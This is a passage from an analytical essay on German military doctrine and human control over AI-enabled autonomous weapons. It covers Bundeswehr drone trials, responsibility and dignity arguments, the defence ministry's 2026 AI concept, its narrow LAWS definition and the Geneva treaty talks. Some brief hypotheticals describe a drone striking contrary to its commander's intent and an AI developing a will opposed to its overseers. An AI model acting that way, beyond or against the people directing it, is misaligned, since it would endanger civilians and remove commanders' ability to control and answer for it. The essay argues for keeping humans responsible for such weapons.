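The Bundeswehr has begun testing these systems, mostly to find out whether they work. It tested the reconnaissance and strike network in early December 2025 at the army's combat training centre in the Altmark, and again in more complex scenarios at Ohrdruf. Spartanat reported in April 2026 that the network had hit fixed and moving targets and was on schedule. This is decent evidence that the parts work together on a training ground, but it does not help to choose between the two predictions, because the network could hit a target whether a sergeant or a brigade's software picked it.

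Brigade 45's exercise in Lithuania in June 2026 came closer to the conditions that matter, because it involved drones overhead and electronic jamming, which dpa-AFX reported in *Übung in Litauen* (2026). Jamming can show whether a unit keeps functioning without its communication links. Umpires would have to record who made the decisions before and after the links failed to learn who takes them over.

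*Bundeswehr-Software macht zivile Drohnen kriegstüchtig* (Wegner, 2026) describes how Bundeswehr programmers very quickly connected civilian drones to the command system in July, during the training event Digital Corvus 1. This suggests that the forces can adapt their equipment without waiting for a manufacturer, which favours local initiative, but the connection also lets headquarters see what the drones film.

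The most recent trials began on 22 November 2026. *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes them as the army's first tactical tests of loitering munitions. *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition* (Linnemann, 2026) reports that Brigadier General Christoph Huber, the brigade's commander, had announced them beforehand. The tests combine the munitions with an AI targeting tool, so they could show how crews divide the work with software, but they are too recent to support conclusions about command.

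For now, old habits may matter more than either prediction. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* (June 2026), Frank Werner, a researcher at the Bundeswehr's defence think tank in Hamburg, judged that the forces had so far treated AI as an addition to traditional weapons and concepts. He regretted this because he thought it wasted the technology's potential. Treating AI this way also means the army has not yet committed itself to central direction, and officers can still decide how much of it they want.

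A useful trial would run the same night operation twice with the same squads, once with a working network and once with a link that fails without warning. Umpires would count how often headquarters overrode squad leaders and how often squad leaders departed from the plan. They should repeat the trial after the squads have spent half a year following assignments from the software. If the leaders then wait for the link to return, mission command has weakened without anyone deciding to abolish it. The handbook gives a reason to expect this, since it says units need room to practise independently and learn from their mistakes. An army that directs its squads centrally in every exercise cannot count on their initiative when the network fails.

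### Could a machine be the subordinate?

If a drone has to act alone anyway, Meinert might treat it as he treats Lorenz. He would give it a goal, an area, a time limit and a list of things it must not attack, and let it choose its own route and timing. The idea is attractive because mission command already addresses the similar problem of directing someone whom the commander cannot reach and whose actions he cannot fully foresee. Meinert would also have to write down his intent and limits carefully, which is worth doing with any weapon.

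The Bundeswehr says mission command depends on four things: the superior's intent, independence, skill and mutual trust. A drone can have skill, which tests can measure, and it can be independent in the sense that it can find a new route around a storm. Acting on the superior's intent is harder for it. Suppose the launcher's crew have run away and refugees are resting in its shade. Lorenz would see that destroying the launcher no longer protects the road, but a drone with the goal "destroy the launcher" would still dive at it. Its programmers could add a rule about abandoned vehicles, but mission command exists for situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

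Metis argued in 2024 that machines do not really decide, because they cannot imagine futures of their own accord or reflect on and justify their choices. The technical part of this argument soon became dated. AI models now write plans, revise them and give reasons, and if Meinert had told one why the road matters, it might well leave the abandoned launcher alone. People can argue about whether this is understanding, but Meinert needs to know how reliably the machine serves his purpose in situations that its makers did not foresee. Tests can partly answer that, and the answer may keep improving.

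Better models do not remove the objection about responsibility. When Meinert gives Lorenz latitude, he also gives the sergeant a share of the responsibility, so both men answer for the result. Lorenz can refuse a criminal order, and Meinert can reprimand him for a reckless choice. A drone cannot take a share of the responsibility, so giving it more latitude means that Meinert answers for more choices he did not make.

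Trust fails for a related reason. The handbook expects subordinates to trust that their superiors give only orders that are feasible, lawful and legitimate. When superiors break that trust, soldiers complain, refuse the order or write to the parliamentary commissioner. Meinert can rely on a drone, but it has no trust in him that a bad order could damage.

Some rules of mission command would be dangerous for a machine to follow. "A wrong decision is better than none" is good advice for a sergeant in an ambush, but a drone that cannot tell a launcher from a farm trailer should do nothing. The handbook also asks superiors to tolerate mistakes so that people can learn from them, but if one drone mistakes a trailer for a launcher, every drone with the same software will probably do the same.

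A guard dog would be a better model for Meinert's drone than a sergeant. The dog's handler lets it choose how to run down an intruder, but trains it for months, keeps it on a leash near children and answers for it if it bites the wrong person. The dog's independence does not give it a position in the chain of command. Meinert could likewise use the form of a mission order for his drone, and give it only as much freedom as he is prepared to answer for alone.

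## The argument from Innere Führung to human control

Suppose Meinert treats his drone like a guard dog and is prepared to answer for everything it does. He might then let it choose whom to kill. Many German officers, politicians and scholars think Innere Führung rules this out. Their argument has four steps:

1. In the Bundeswehr, only responsible persons whom the Basic Law binds may use force.
2. People can be responsible for an act only if they understand it and have the power to decide about it.
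3. A machine has neither a conscience nor responsibility.
4. So decisions over life and death must stay with people.

The first three steps do not quite establish the fourth. They show that a drone cannot be the one who uses force in the doctrine's sense, but Meinert can reply that he is using force and the drone is only his weapon. Answering him requires another premise, that whoever lets a machine pick the target has not understood and decided enough to be responsible for the death. Most of the disagreement among the doctrine's supporters is about this premise, which they seldom state.

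### Baudissin and his readers

Writers who apply the doctrine to AI like to quote Baudissin's 1954 remark that the deadlier and longer-ranged weapons become, the more the people behind them need to know what they are doing. He argued that without moral ties a soldier could become a mere "functionary of violence" (translated). The remark appears in Bodemann and Popp's essay *Innere Führung im Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz* and in an article that Wolfgang Koch, a computer scientist in defence research, wrote for the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2021). Several of the writers applied the doctrine to AI in *Bundeswehr of the Future*, by Lammert and Koch, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a think tank close to the Christian Democrats, published after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

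Koch also quotes Baudissin as welcoming automation in 1957 because it would free human intelligence for work that suits human beings. But Baudissin was alarmed by soldiers who enjoy making things function and resign themselves to whatever the technology does. He thought this attitude as dangerous as the old aristocratic dash, because it tempts people to use as much force as they can. Bodemann and Popp note that he was writing with nuclear weapons in mind. The crew of a nuclear rocket knew its target as a point on a map and could not see the people there. Baudissin's view therefore supports the demand for understanding, but it does not settle how close to the target the decision has to be made.

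Major General André Bodemann and Lieutenant Colonel Peter Popp take the argument furthest. Since a citizen in uniform obeys as conscience directs, they treat the individual conscience as the final authority, which AI must not replace. If a machine made the final decision, they write, it would end Innere Führung. They want soldiers to check AI's solutions the way a sound engineer once checked a tape, by listening to what the machine had just recorded. The comparison works for a recommendation but poorly for a strike, because the engineer hears a mistake only after it is on the tape.

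Eva Högl, then the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, and Jüngst are more cautious in *Innere Führung und Künstliche Intelligenz zusammen denken und gestalten*. They think earlier changes such as missions abroad affected only parts of the doctrine, whereas AI affects its picture of the soldier as someone who acts on his own responsibility. If machines decided everything, soldiers would become spectators, which Högl and Jüngst find hard to reconcile with Innere Führung. But they admit that the principle of human responsibility raises awkward questions about whether people must be able to intervene at the start of a process, in the middle or just before the machine acts, or whether a check afterwards might be enough. They think the answer depends on the use, except that a human being must always make the final decision on using lethal weapons. This still leaves open whether Meinert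 "uses" the drone when he launches it or when it dives.

Koch argues that a person is somebody, while a machine remains something, however clever it becomes. He concludes that people can never hand their responsibility to a machine. In the closing essay of the KAS volume, he even says that AI becomes dangerous only when people refuse to take responsibility. But he does not conclude that they must approve every attack. In his article for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, he calls it misleading to demand that an operator be able to intervene at all times, and considers fully automated weapons on uncrewed platforms justifiable, even necessary, in some situations. He also reports a German consensus that the final decision on armed force belongs to a human. He can hold both views only if switching a weapon on can count as the final decision.

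Interest in the connection has since spread beyond the KAS circle. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir* (Schmiedchen, von Gernler et al., 2026), a handbook from an association of German scientists, includes an essay by Simon and Purper on the ethics of military AI and the role of Innere Führung. The essay appears next to a chapter on AI and nuclear weapons, in a part about the consequences of military AI for security and peace.

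### Is the machine using force, or the soldier?

Few people in the Bundeswehr would dispute that only responsible persons may use force. Markus Grübel, a member of parliament, and Sonja Müller write in the KAS volume that soldiers must know what is good and bad, and what they may do to civilians and enemy fighters. But this demand on soldiers does not determine which devices they may set in motion. The Bundeswehr kept anti-personnel mines until the 1990s, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. If Innere Führung was compatible with mines for forty years, it is hard to conclude from it alone that a weapon must never act without a person.

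One answer is that autonomous weapons are new. Werner argues that no army has handed the "decision" to kill to machines in this form before, and that society will accept a military doctrine on AI only if its ethical basis is sound. Ansgar Rieks, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy chief of the German air force, gives this novelty less weight. In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an interview he and Koch gave to Ethics and Armed Forces, he recalls that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139 because shooting from a distance was unchivalrous, and distances have only grown since.

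The crossbow is a poor parallel to the autonomous drone, because the archer still aimed at someone. The drone sorts what it finds into targets and everything else, and Werner is right that this is new. But a mine is worse for its victims, because it does no sorting. The novelty of such drones is a reason for the Bundeswehr to think harder about them, but it does not show that the soldier who launches one is no longer the person using force.

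### How much a person has to understand

Högl and Jüngst give the best example of why responsibility requires understanding, and it involves no weapon. In 2021 a Bundeswehr command began testing Prometheus, a program that sorts news reports to warn of crises. It reduces more than 10,000 reports a day to about 50 for an officer to see. Högl and Jüngst argue that soldiers cannot make a decision of conscience based on what the program shows them unless they know, at least in outline, which sources it reads and how it selects from them. Meinert is in the same position when software leaves out the village policeman's call.

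In *Eine gesellschaftliche Verantwortung für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz?*, Serap Güler, a Christian Democratic member of parliament, takes the opposite view. She sees no need to debate AI and Innere Führung as long as AI only finds possible targets and a soldier decides whether to fire. In her opinion, that raises no new legal or ethical questions. The Prometheus example counts against her view, because a soldier who keeps the power to decide may still have lost the knowledge that makes the decision his own.

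Nobody needs to understand everything, though. Rieks points out that drivers use satellite navigation without knowing how it works. Koch compares the user of an AI system to a hunter, who cannot see into his dog's soul but knows from long training what the dog will do. These comparisons suggest a sensible standard: Meinert must be able to foresee what the drone will do where he sends it, but need not be able to explain its code. But a hunter gets to know one dog over several seasons. If an update changes the drone's software overnight, Meinert can no longer rely on what he has learned about its behaviour, even though it looks the same.

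### Why conscience matters

Most of the writers treat the claim that machines have no conscience as the safest step in the argument. Bodemann and Popp support it with a scale of five levels of intelligence by Ralf Otte, a professor of automation. Otte puts current AI on the third level, creative intelligence, and conscious understanding on the fourth. Machines with a concept of themselves would be on the fifth, and probably will not exist this century. This is a forecast, and because forecasts about AI have a poor record, a doctrine whose core is supposed to be unchangeable should not rest on one.

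Even if a program could reason about right and wrong as well as a good chaplain, it would have sworn no oath, hold no citizen's rights and have nothing to lose if a court found against it. In Bodemann and Popp's view, AI would become truly dangerous if it developed a will of its own that contradicted ours. Yet under Innere Führung, a soldier who receives a criminal order should have such a will. People trust the soldier's independent will because they can question him, know roughly how he came by his convictions and can hold him to account. Until they can do the same with a machine, it makes little practical difference whether it has a conscience in some deeper sense.

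Conscience also matters more for using violence than for stopping it. Rieks mentions the 2016 attack on the Christmas market at Breitscheidplatz in Berlin, where the attacker wanted to drive on but the lorry braked automatically after the collision. Nobody objects that a machine without a conscience stopped the lorry. A machine that only holds back violence does not infringe anyone's right to life, so Meinert could let the drone abandon an attack without human approval even if he reserved every decision to attack for a person.

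### One decision per target or one per mission?

Koch gives the example of a frigate at sea to show how one decision can cover many targets. The frigate is under attack by sea skimmers, missiles that fly just above the waves, and the crew detects them so late that the ship's defences have to run fully automatically. The commander makes one decision, to switch the defences on. Other people made earlier decisions when they planned the mission and designed the system. Koch adds that no commander would switch the system on while arriving in Kiel during Kiel Week, the sailing festival.

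The remark about Kiel Week suggests that one decision for the whole mission is enough if nothing the commander could learn about a particular target would change his mind. That condition holds on an empty sea, but during Kiel Week a closer look might show him a family on a yacht.

Meinert's box of four by six kilometres is more like Kiel. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to hide in any of twenty places there, and people still live beside four of them, but Meinert does not know which four. If he launches the autonomous drone and it finds the launcher, it has a one-in-five chance of striking close to a family. He can understand that risk, decide to take it and answer for it afterwards, so he meets the conditions of responsibility. If someone looked at the target first, he could wait in those four cases. Meinert is already responsible without a decision at the target, but such a decision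 gives somebody a chance to spare the family.

The Bundeswehr's handbook gives only weak support for late decisions. In it, the Bundeswehr asks for responsibility at the lowest possible level, where decisions take direct effect. Taken literally, that means Behrens at his screen, but the passage is meant to make soldiers more agile and willing to take risks, and it is not about targeting.

The later decision is not always better informed, since Meinert has far more time to prepare than Behrens has at his screen. The test therefore favours having a person decide at the target where the surroundings can still reveal something that matters, but only if that person has the time and information to notice it.

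### Does dignity forbid killing by algorithm?

Some critics would object even if Meinert were fully responsible, because of what the drone does to the person it kills. Pope Francis took this position at the G7 summit on 14 June 2024, when he called for a ban on autonomous weapons. He held that letting an AI decide to kill someone violates human dignity. The supervisor of Engelhardt's doctoral thesis on the ethics of these weapons recalls the speech in his foreword, but adds that he learned from the thesis that theology also offers arguments in favour of such weapons.

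In German constitutional thinking, respect for dignity means that nobody may treat a person as a mere object. An essay on the added value of the human soldier, in the volume by Lammert and Koch, applies this to war. The essay argues that dignity forbids subjecting an individual to an instrumental calculation, and that empathy disappears with the human soldier. It concludes that there are at least doubts about the claim, made by defenders of combat robots, that machines without emotions would fight more humanely. In the same volume, the philosopher Markus Gabriel finds dignity above all in people who make value judgments. On his account, Behrens's dignity is at stake as well as the family's, because a system that makes him a spectator takes away a judgment that ought to be his.

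The objection could mean that dignity forbids all killing by algorithm, or that it forbids killing without judgment, whether a person or a machine does it. The political scientist Frank Sauer states the objection in the KAS volume with an exception for self-defence, which supports the second reading. German law does not let anyone weigh dignity against other goods. If killing by algorithm always violated dignity, the frigate's crew could not let their automatic guns shoot down an attacking pilot even to save their own lives. The exception makes sense if the problem is missing judgment, because the commander judged beforehand that the ship may stop anyone who attacks it, and the pilot has made himself a target by what he is doing at that moment.

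In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. The court held that this would violate the dignity of innocent passengers by using them as a means to save others, but saw no such violation if only the attackers were on board. Koch reads the ruling as a ban on turning such choices into algorithms, which would also support human control. This reading is doubtful, since the court found a violation of dignity even though a human being would have given the order.

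If dignity requires judgment, the objection is narrower than the Pope's version because it allows some autonomous weapons, such as the frigate's guns on the open sea. It is also wider, because it applies to a human operator who approves a strike every few seconds without looking. And it explains what is wrong with sending the drone into the box better than responsibility does. Meinert answers for the risk, but nobody has asked whether this family, on this farm, may be put in danger. The people in the launcher also have dignity, but since they are firing at the road, Meinert can judge beforehand that he may attack them.

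Ellen Ueberschär, a theologian, considers dignity the right starting point because religions, philosophies and legal systems all over the world contain it in some form. In her paper for the FCAS Forum, a site about responsible technology in a European combat aircraft project, she also quotes two critics, Constanze Kurz and Frank Rieger, who complain that ethicists offer "hopelessly abstract" models (translated) when someone asks where the limits are. They have a point, because an engineer cannot work out from dignity how many seconds an operator needs, but people can still recognise clear violations of an abstract principle.

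### Duties that point the other way

Innere Führung also obliges superiors to look after their soldiers, and Bodemann and Popp infer from this that superiors would be grossly negligent to ignore AI. Behrens, for example, has to stay in radio contact with the drone to approve each attack, and the enemy can locate his transmitter and shell it. With an autonomous drone, the crew could launch and drive away. That would be safer for Behrens but more dangerous for the family at the farm.

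Güler bases this duty of care on the constitution. Soldiers, like all citizens, have a right to bodily integrity under article 2 of the Basic Law. She argues that because Parliament sends them into danger, it owes them the best possible equipment and may give them any weapon that German or international law does not forbid. She thinks the caution that the constitution requires before Germany sends troops abroad does not apply to equipping them. She concludes that the state has a duty to keep bringing new technology into the Bundeswehr, and complains that exaggerated warnings about "dehumanised war" (translated) have slowed this process.

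Güler's argument cannot justify autonomous weapons by itself, although a parliament that sends people into battle certainly owes them good equipment. The Basic Law is German law, so if its guarantee of dignity forbids a weapon, parliament may not provide it. Her argument therefore depends on the outcome of the debate about dignity. People other than soldiers also have a right to bodily integrity, which soldiers have to respect. Nor does a duty to modernise require a particular machine. Better armour and radios that resist jamming would also protect Behrens, and they would leave the decision with him. Güler herself warns that the state must not use the protection of its soldiers as an excuse for delegating responsibility, and that the most efficient equipment is not automatically the right equipment.

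Koch and Rieks make a bolder claim in the interview with Ethics and Armed Forces. Koch says that anyone who does without superior technology gives up the ability to act responsibly. Part of their case, which Rieks makes, is that a better picture of the situation and more accurate weapons make it easier to follow ethical criteria. That is true of a camera that shows Behrens the whole farmyard, but it is an argument for giving people better tools. Rieks mostly uses it that way. He wants AI because people cannot otherwise keep up, and he insists that a person must always be able to override it.

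He also gives an example that weakens his case for the override. In 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their automatic warning systems would have prevented the crash if an overburdened air traffic controller had not intervened. Human intervention can kill people, particularly when events are fast and the danger is well defined, as on board the frigate. The lesson does not apply in the farmyard, where the danger is that the system has missed something.

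Rieks also says that if Germany banned military AI and its enemies did not, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely and lost every conflict. This is a serious objection, because an army that cannot defend a democracy is no use to its citizens. But the argument would justify any weapon that wins, including weapons that Rieks would reject. Bodemann and Popp describe the task better when they ask how soldiers can use weapons to protect freedom without undermining it. Another KAS paper, *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, puts more weight on speed. It recommends clear responsibilities and basic trust in the Bundeswehr's AI to avoid paralysed decisions. The paper treats responsibility as a way to help an army act quickly, whereas Baudissin also meant it to make soldiers hesitate.

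### Who answers, and when someone must act

The argument from Innere Führung shows that someone must answer for what a weapon does. Koch, who would allow fully automated weapons, agrees with Bodemann and Popp on this. That alone means Meinert may not launch a drone whose behaviour he cannot foresee, or explain a death afterwards by saying that the system decided. If nobody in the chain of command understands a weapon well enough to answer for it, the Bundeswehr should not use it, even if a gap in responsibility would suit everyone involved.

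The argument is much weaker on when a person must act. Responsibility alone allows a single decision before launch, if the person making it knows enough. Justifying a stricter rule for places where civilians may be present also requires the dignity argument and facts about the place, which no general doctrine contains. Governments have found the timing difficult too. The SWP, a research institute in Berlin, noted in 2021 that Germany, France and Spain had not yet agreed how far the weapons of their joint combat aircraft project might act independently. Even if all three had promised to keep a human responsible, they could still have built different weapons.

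## What human control means in German policy

Germany, France and Spain had left open how far their combat aircraft might act independently, but the German defence ministry had to decide what to require of its own forces. It did so in its 2026 AI concept, which took effect on 9 April. The ministry wants AI to fit Innere Führung, but it took its detailed conditions for weapons from Germany's diplomacy with France and at the United Nations. The ministry also admits that states have no common understanding of how to put human control into practice.

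### Control and interaction

In the concept, the BMVg distinguishes human control from human interaction. Behrens interacts with his drone when he looks at its picture and approves or rejects the attack. Control covers all the ways people govern the weapon, including training, testing, limits on the mission and the chain of command. The ministry says people take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon strictly requires this. How much interaction is necessary depends on the operation. Less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in a city.

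The distinction is useful because control and interaction can exist without each other. On the open sea, a frigate's crew control their automatic guns if they have tested them thoroughly and know what the guns will fire at, even though nobody approves each shot. If Behrens approves a strike that untested software proposes, he interacts with the weapon but hardly controls it. An army that only counted approvals would miss this difference.

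The ministry's reason is stronger than its examples. The sea is not always empty, as the frigate at Kiel Week showed, and airliners may be flying near an air battle. Commanders should therefore consider who might be nearby, not only whether they are fighting on land, at sea or in the air.

"Whenever possible" is harder to apply. When jamming cuts the link to the drone, Behrens cannot approve anything. On a lenient reading, interaction is impossible, so Meinert may let the drone attack by itself. On a strict reading, an area with inhabited farms requires interaction, so the drone has to stay on the ground until the link works again. The strict reading fits better with the ministry's view that the surroundings determine how much interaction is necessary. But the ministry names no place where a person must always approve the attack, not even a city. A commander whose road is under fire will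 prefer the lenient reading.

In the same part of the concept, the ministry says that people keep control of critical decisions and that AI is a tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. This matches the promise on the Bundeswehr's web page. If the critical decision is the one to launch, the ministry can keep its word without having a person approve every attack, though someone who reads only these assurances will probably expect that approval.

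### The Franco-German conditions

Germany had already committed politically to human control in the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, which the French presidency published in February 2025. According to the BMVg, Germany promised "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of military force, within a responsible chain of command. The declaration is not a treaty, so no court can enforce it. In the concept, the ministry requires its own organisation to ensure such judgement and control for weapons with autonomous functions.

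The ministry then lists what Germany and France think people have to do for this to be the case. It leaves the list open to additions and does not sort it by time, but most of the work clearly comes before a mission.

| What people must do | When |
|---|---|
| Receive appropriate training | Before |
| Understand how the weapon works, what it does and how its surroundings affect it | Before |
| Be able to evaluate and monitor its reliability | Before, and during the mission if the weapon reports back |
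| Be able to set and validate the rules for its use | Before |
| Set precise limits for its missions, including the goal, target types, duration and area | Before, but the weapon has to keep to them during the mission |
| Make it reliable, safe and predictable through testing and certification, and secure it against unwanted access | Before, but the security has to hold during the mission |
| Review whether the weapon is legal | Before the Bundeswehr introduces it |
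| Bear responsibility for the decision to use it, for its settings and for any violations of humanitarian law | From the decision onwards, including after the mission |
| Use it only within a responsible human chain of command | Before and during |

The legal review follows Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that wants a new weapon has to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. In Germany, the ministry orders this review and keeps it separate from the technical approval that every AI system needs.

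People can control a great deal through the limits they set before launch. Fersen (2026) reports in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that, in the Red Cross's assessment, it becomes harder to predict whom such weapons will hit the longer they operate and the wider the area. Suppose Meinert's drone comes across one farm trailer per ten square kilometres per hour, and mistakes one trailer in fifty for a launcher. In two hours over his box of 24 square kilometres, it will see about five trailers, and the chance that it attacks one of them is nearly one in ten. If he confines it to a single square kilometre of woodland for ten minutes, the chance falls to about one in 3,000. The chance of finding the launcher also falls, so this helps him only if he already has a good idea where it is.

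People have much less to do once the mission has begun. They can monitor a weapon's reliability only if it sends back data. The BMVg wants to automate part of this monitoring and to be able to update AI models during a mission, after the new version has passed validation. Both require a connection, as does following the ministry's general advice to let an AI system start working and then decide from its first results how to proceed. When the enemy jams the link to Meinert's drone, control depends entirely on what people did before the launch and what the makers programmed the drone to do when it loses contact.

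The ministry's list also does not explicitly require that people be able to stop the weapon or call it back. The Bundestag research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), completed on 6 November, does include such a requirement. It responds to a request to explain when a person's part in the decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. Its criteria are that people understand the system, can predict what it will do, can monitor it, have effective means of intervening, and can be held responsible. It treats lost data links and swarms as special cases. A means of intervening would be a sensible addition to the Franco-German list, but the requirement could not be absolute, because a drone that loses its link cannot receive an order to stop. Its makers can, however, design it to break off when that happens.

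### What the ministry counts as LAWS

"LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, and most people who use the term mean any weapon that attacks without a person's approval. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that this is also how people commonly describe autonomous weapon systems. The BMVg, which agreed its definition with the foreign ministry, asks for far more. A weapon is a LAWS only if all of the following are true:

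- Its primary purpose is to use lethal force against persons alone.
- It operates without any human influence or control.
- It perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation, decides and acts rationally.
- It evaluates the result and learns from it.

Taken literally, the second requirement rules out almost every weapon, because a commander who chooses where to launch a weapon has influenced it. The requirement makes more sense if it refers only to influence after activation, as the four cases below assume. The word "rationally" is also odd, because a weapon that killed people at random would not qualify.

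Suppose first that a loitering munition searches a valley for tanks and attacks them without human approval. It kills the crew of every tank it hits. But because its purpose is to destroy vehicles, it does not use force exclusively against persons and is therefore not a LAWS.

A ship's close-in defence gun falls outside the definition on three counts: it targets missiles rather than people, its crew can switch it off, and it usually follows fixed rules. Few people would want to ban it. Fersen notes that the Red Cross does count such defences as autonomous weapons, and that many of them work without AI.

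The hardest case is a swarm of forty drones that searches a city for armed people. The drones share what they see and adjust their search after each attack. If they are meant only to kill people and nobody can recall them, they could be LAWS. Their manufacturer could easily take them out of that definition by adding pickup trucks to the list of targets, stopping the drones from learning, or giving the commander a way to recall them. Of these changes, only the ability to recall the drones would help the people in the streets.

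A final example is a gun beside a border fence that fires at any upright, warm shape that crosses a line. Its purpose is to kill people, and nobody approves the shots. Its software never changes, so it does not count as a LAWS. Fixed software makes the gun more predictable, which is an advantage in most weapons, but this gun would predictably shoot anyone who climbed over the fence, including a child.

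| System | Against persons alone? | No influence after activation? | Learns from its results? | LAWS for the ministry? | Autonomous weapon in the common sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition hunting tanks | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ship's defence gun | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Swarm hunting armed people in a city | Yes | Yes, if nobody can recall it | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
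| Border gun that does not learn | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Elsewhere in the concept, the ministry wants the Bundeswehr to keep the development of AI systems, particularly machine learning, separate from their use, so that weapons do not end up in an undefined state. This is a good safety rule. It also means that a German weapon that follows the ministry's rules will normally not learn from its own attacks. Such a weapon will therefore not meet the learning requirement for a LAWS, regardless of whom it kills.

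### Why define the term so narrowly?

A narrow definition makes a ban easier to agree on, because states will more readily give up a weapon that none of them needs than one they depend on. The common definition covers the automatic guns that protect a frigate's crew, and a treaty that banned those would either lead to deaths or attract few signatures. The BMVg also complains that the public wrongly equates AI in the Bundeswehr with LAWS. Software for sorting drone video is indeed not an autonomous weapon, and a strict definition helps the ministry explain the difference.

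The ministry's best defence is that weapons outside the definition of LAWS are still subject to rules. The Franco-German conditions apply to all weapons with autonomous AI functions, so Meinert's drone needs tests, trained operators, precise limits and a legal review. On this view, the definition marks only the worst case, and the control conditions provide most of the regulation.

However, a ban on weapons that humans cannot influence at all protects nobody, because nobody builds them. Even a ruthless commander has little use for such a weapon, since it might attack his own troops. Sauer, in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, also thinks that lists of criteria such as lethality and the ability to learn cannot work as rules in practice. He expects that almost every weapon will soon be able to select and attack targets by itself at the press of a button.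 In his view, regulators should stop sorting weapons into categories and instead ask what people and machines each do, when and where.

Sauer wants Germany to do without weapons that cannot guarantee effective human control and weapons that target only human beings, for example by their faces, body heat or gait. Either feature would be enough for him to reject a weapon, whereas the ministry calls a weapon a LAWS only if it has both and can also learn. The two approaches differ on the gun at the fence, which Sauer would rule out because it targets people by their body heat. His approach is better because it rules out the weapons people worry about and still allows the frigate's guns.

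The definition can also mislead the public. When a politician says that Germany rejects LAWS, many listeners will think she has ruled out every weapon that attacks without a person's approval. The ministry has not ruled them all out, and in the case of the frigate it has good reasons not to. It should say this openly instead of relying on a term that its audience understands differently.

### What the government told parliament

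The German government used a different test in its April reply to the AfD. In question 18, the AfD members had asked how Germany could argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO develop technical standards for the same autonomous systems. The government distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects weapons beyond human control and wants an international ban on them, and it wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

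This answers the charge of contradiction, because a country can ban cars without brakes and still help to write standards for brakes. The government's test is also better than the ministry's LAWS definition, because it does not depend on whether a weapon learns or whom it is meant to kill. A border gun that nobody controls would be unacceptable under it. But the answer depends on where control ends, which the government did not explain. The conditions in the AI concept suggest that a drone that Meinert has confined to a box and can no longer reach may count as under human control, if he has prepared the mission well. Other NATO members could draw the line elsewhere, and the government's only assurance of coherence is that the responsible offices in the two ministries work closely together.

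In question 16, the members asked how Germany would prevent American or British technical standards from undermining its own ethical criteria, such as the ban on fully autonomous attacks. The government replied that NATO's principles for responsible AI keep law, ethics and technology in harmony throughout a system's life, and that they guide all NATO partners. As the BMVg summarises them, the principles require lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, traceability, reliability and efforts to reduce bias, but a country could meet all of these requirements and still permit attacks that Germany would forbid. The ministry also intends to add national rules to the common framework only where law or politics makes them unavoidable, so that allied systems work together. A German ban on fully autonomous attacks would probably meet that condition, but stricter rules for drones near farms might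 not.

In Question 2, the members asked how Germany would keep its defences effective in future scenarios such as a massive growth in drone swarms, where they thought significant human control would no longer be possible. The Bundesregierung saw no danger and relied on its general assurance that the Bundeswehr obeys the law. That does not answer the question, because a gun can be used lawfully and still fire too late. The ministry's distinction between control and interaction would have allowed a better answer. People cannot approve every shot against a large swarm, but they can still control an automatic gun that fires only at incoming drones, if they have tested it, limited its field of fire and checked what lies beneath.

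### The talks in Geneva

Germany pursues its proposed ban at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties, which have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. Germany and France want all of them to commit to a framework with concrete measures for human control, similar to those listed in the AI concept.

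A group of government experts finished its work in early September 2026 with a non-binding text. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, reports that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until late into the night. Washington mainly wanted latitude in how human judgement is exercised. The head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained that changes in the final hours had weakened the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protection of civilians. Fersen wants humans alone to control every step in the use of military force, and concludes that Germany is keeping its options open on such weapons.

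The convention's review conference met from 16 November to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the final days, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

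The states agreed on this version on 21 November. They will now draw up an instrument by consensus, but they have not settled what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) gives the target date. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Agreeing to write an instrument is some progress, but the ICRC has the better case because, as Løvold points out, the United States and Russia can each still veto any move towards binding rules.

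Germany wants to prohibit weapons beyond human control and restrict the others, the approach described in the words that Russia removed. German diplomats can still argue for this, but they cannot count on a treaty that would bind the Bundeswehr to it. Germany has also endorsed the "Pathways to Action", a political declaration from a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI. The Bundesregierung says it incorporates the declaration's contents into all relevant regulations. German regulations will therefore matter more to Meinert over the next few years than anything agreed in Geneva.

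### Has Germany met Sauer's demand?

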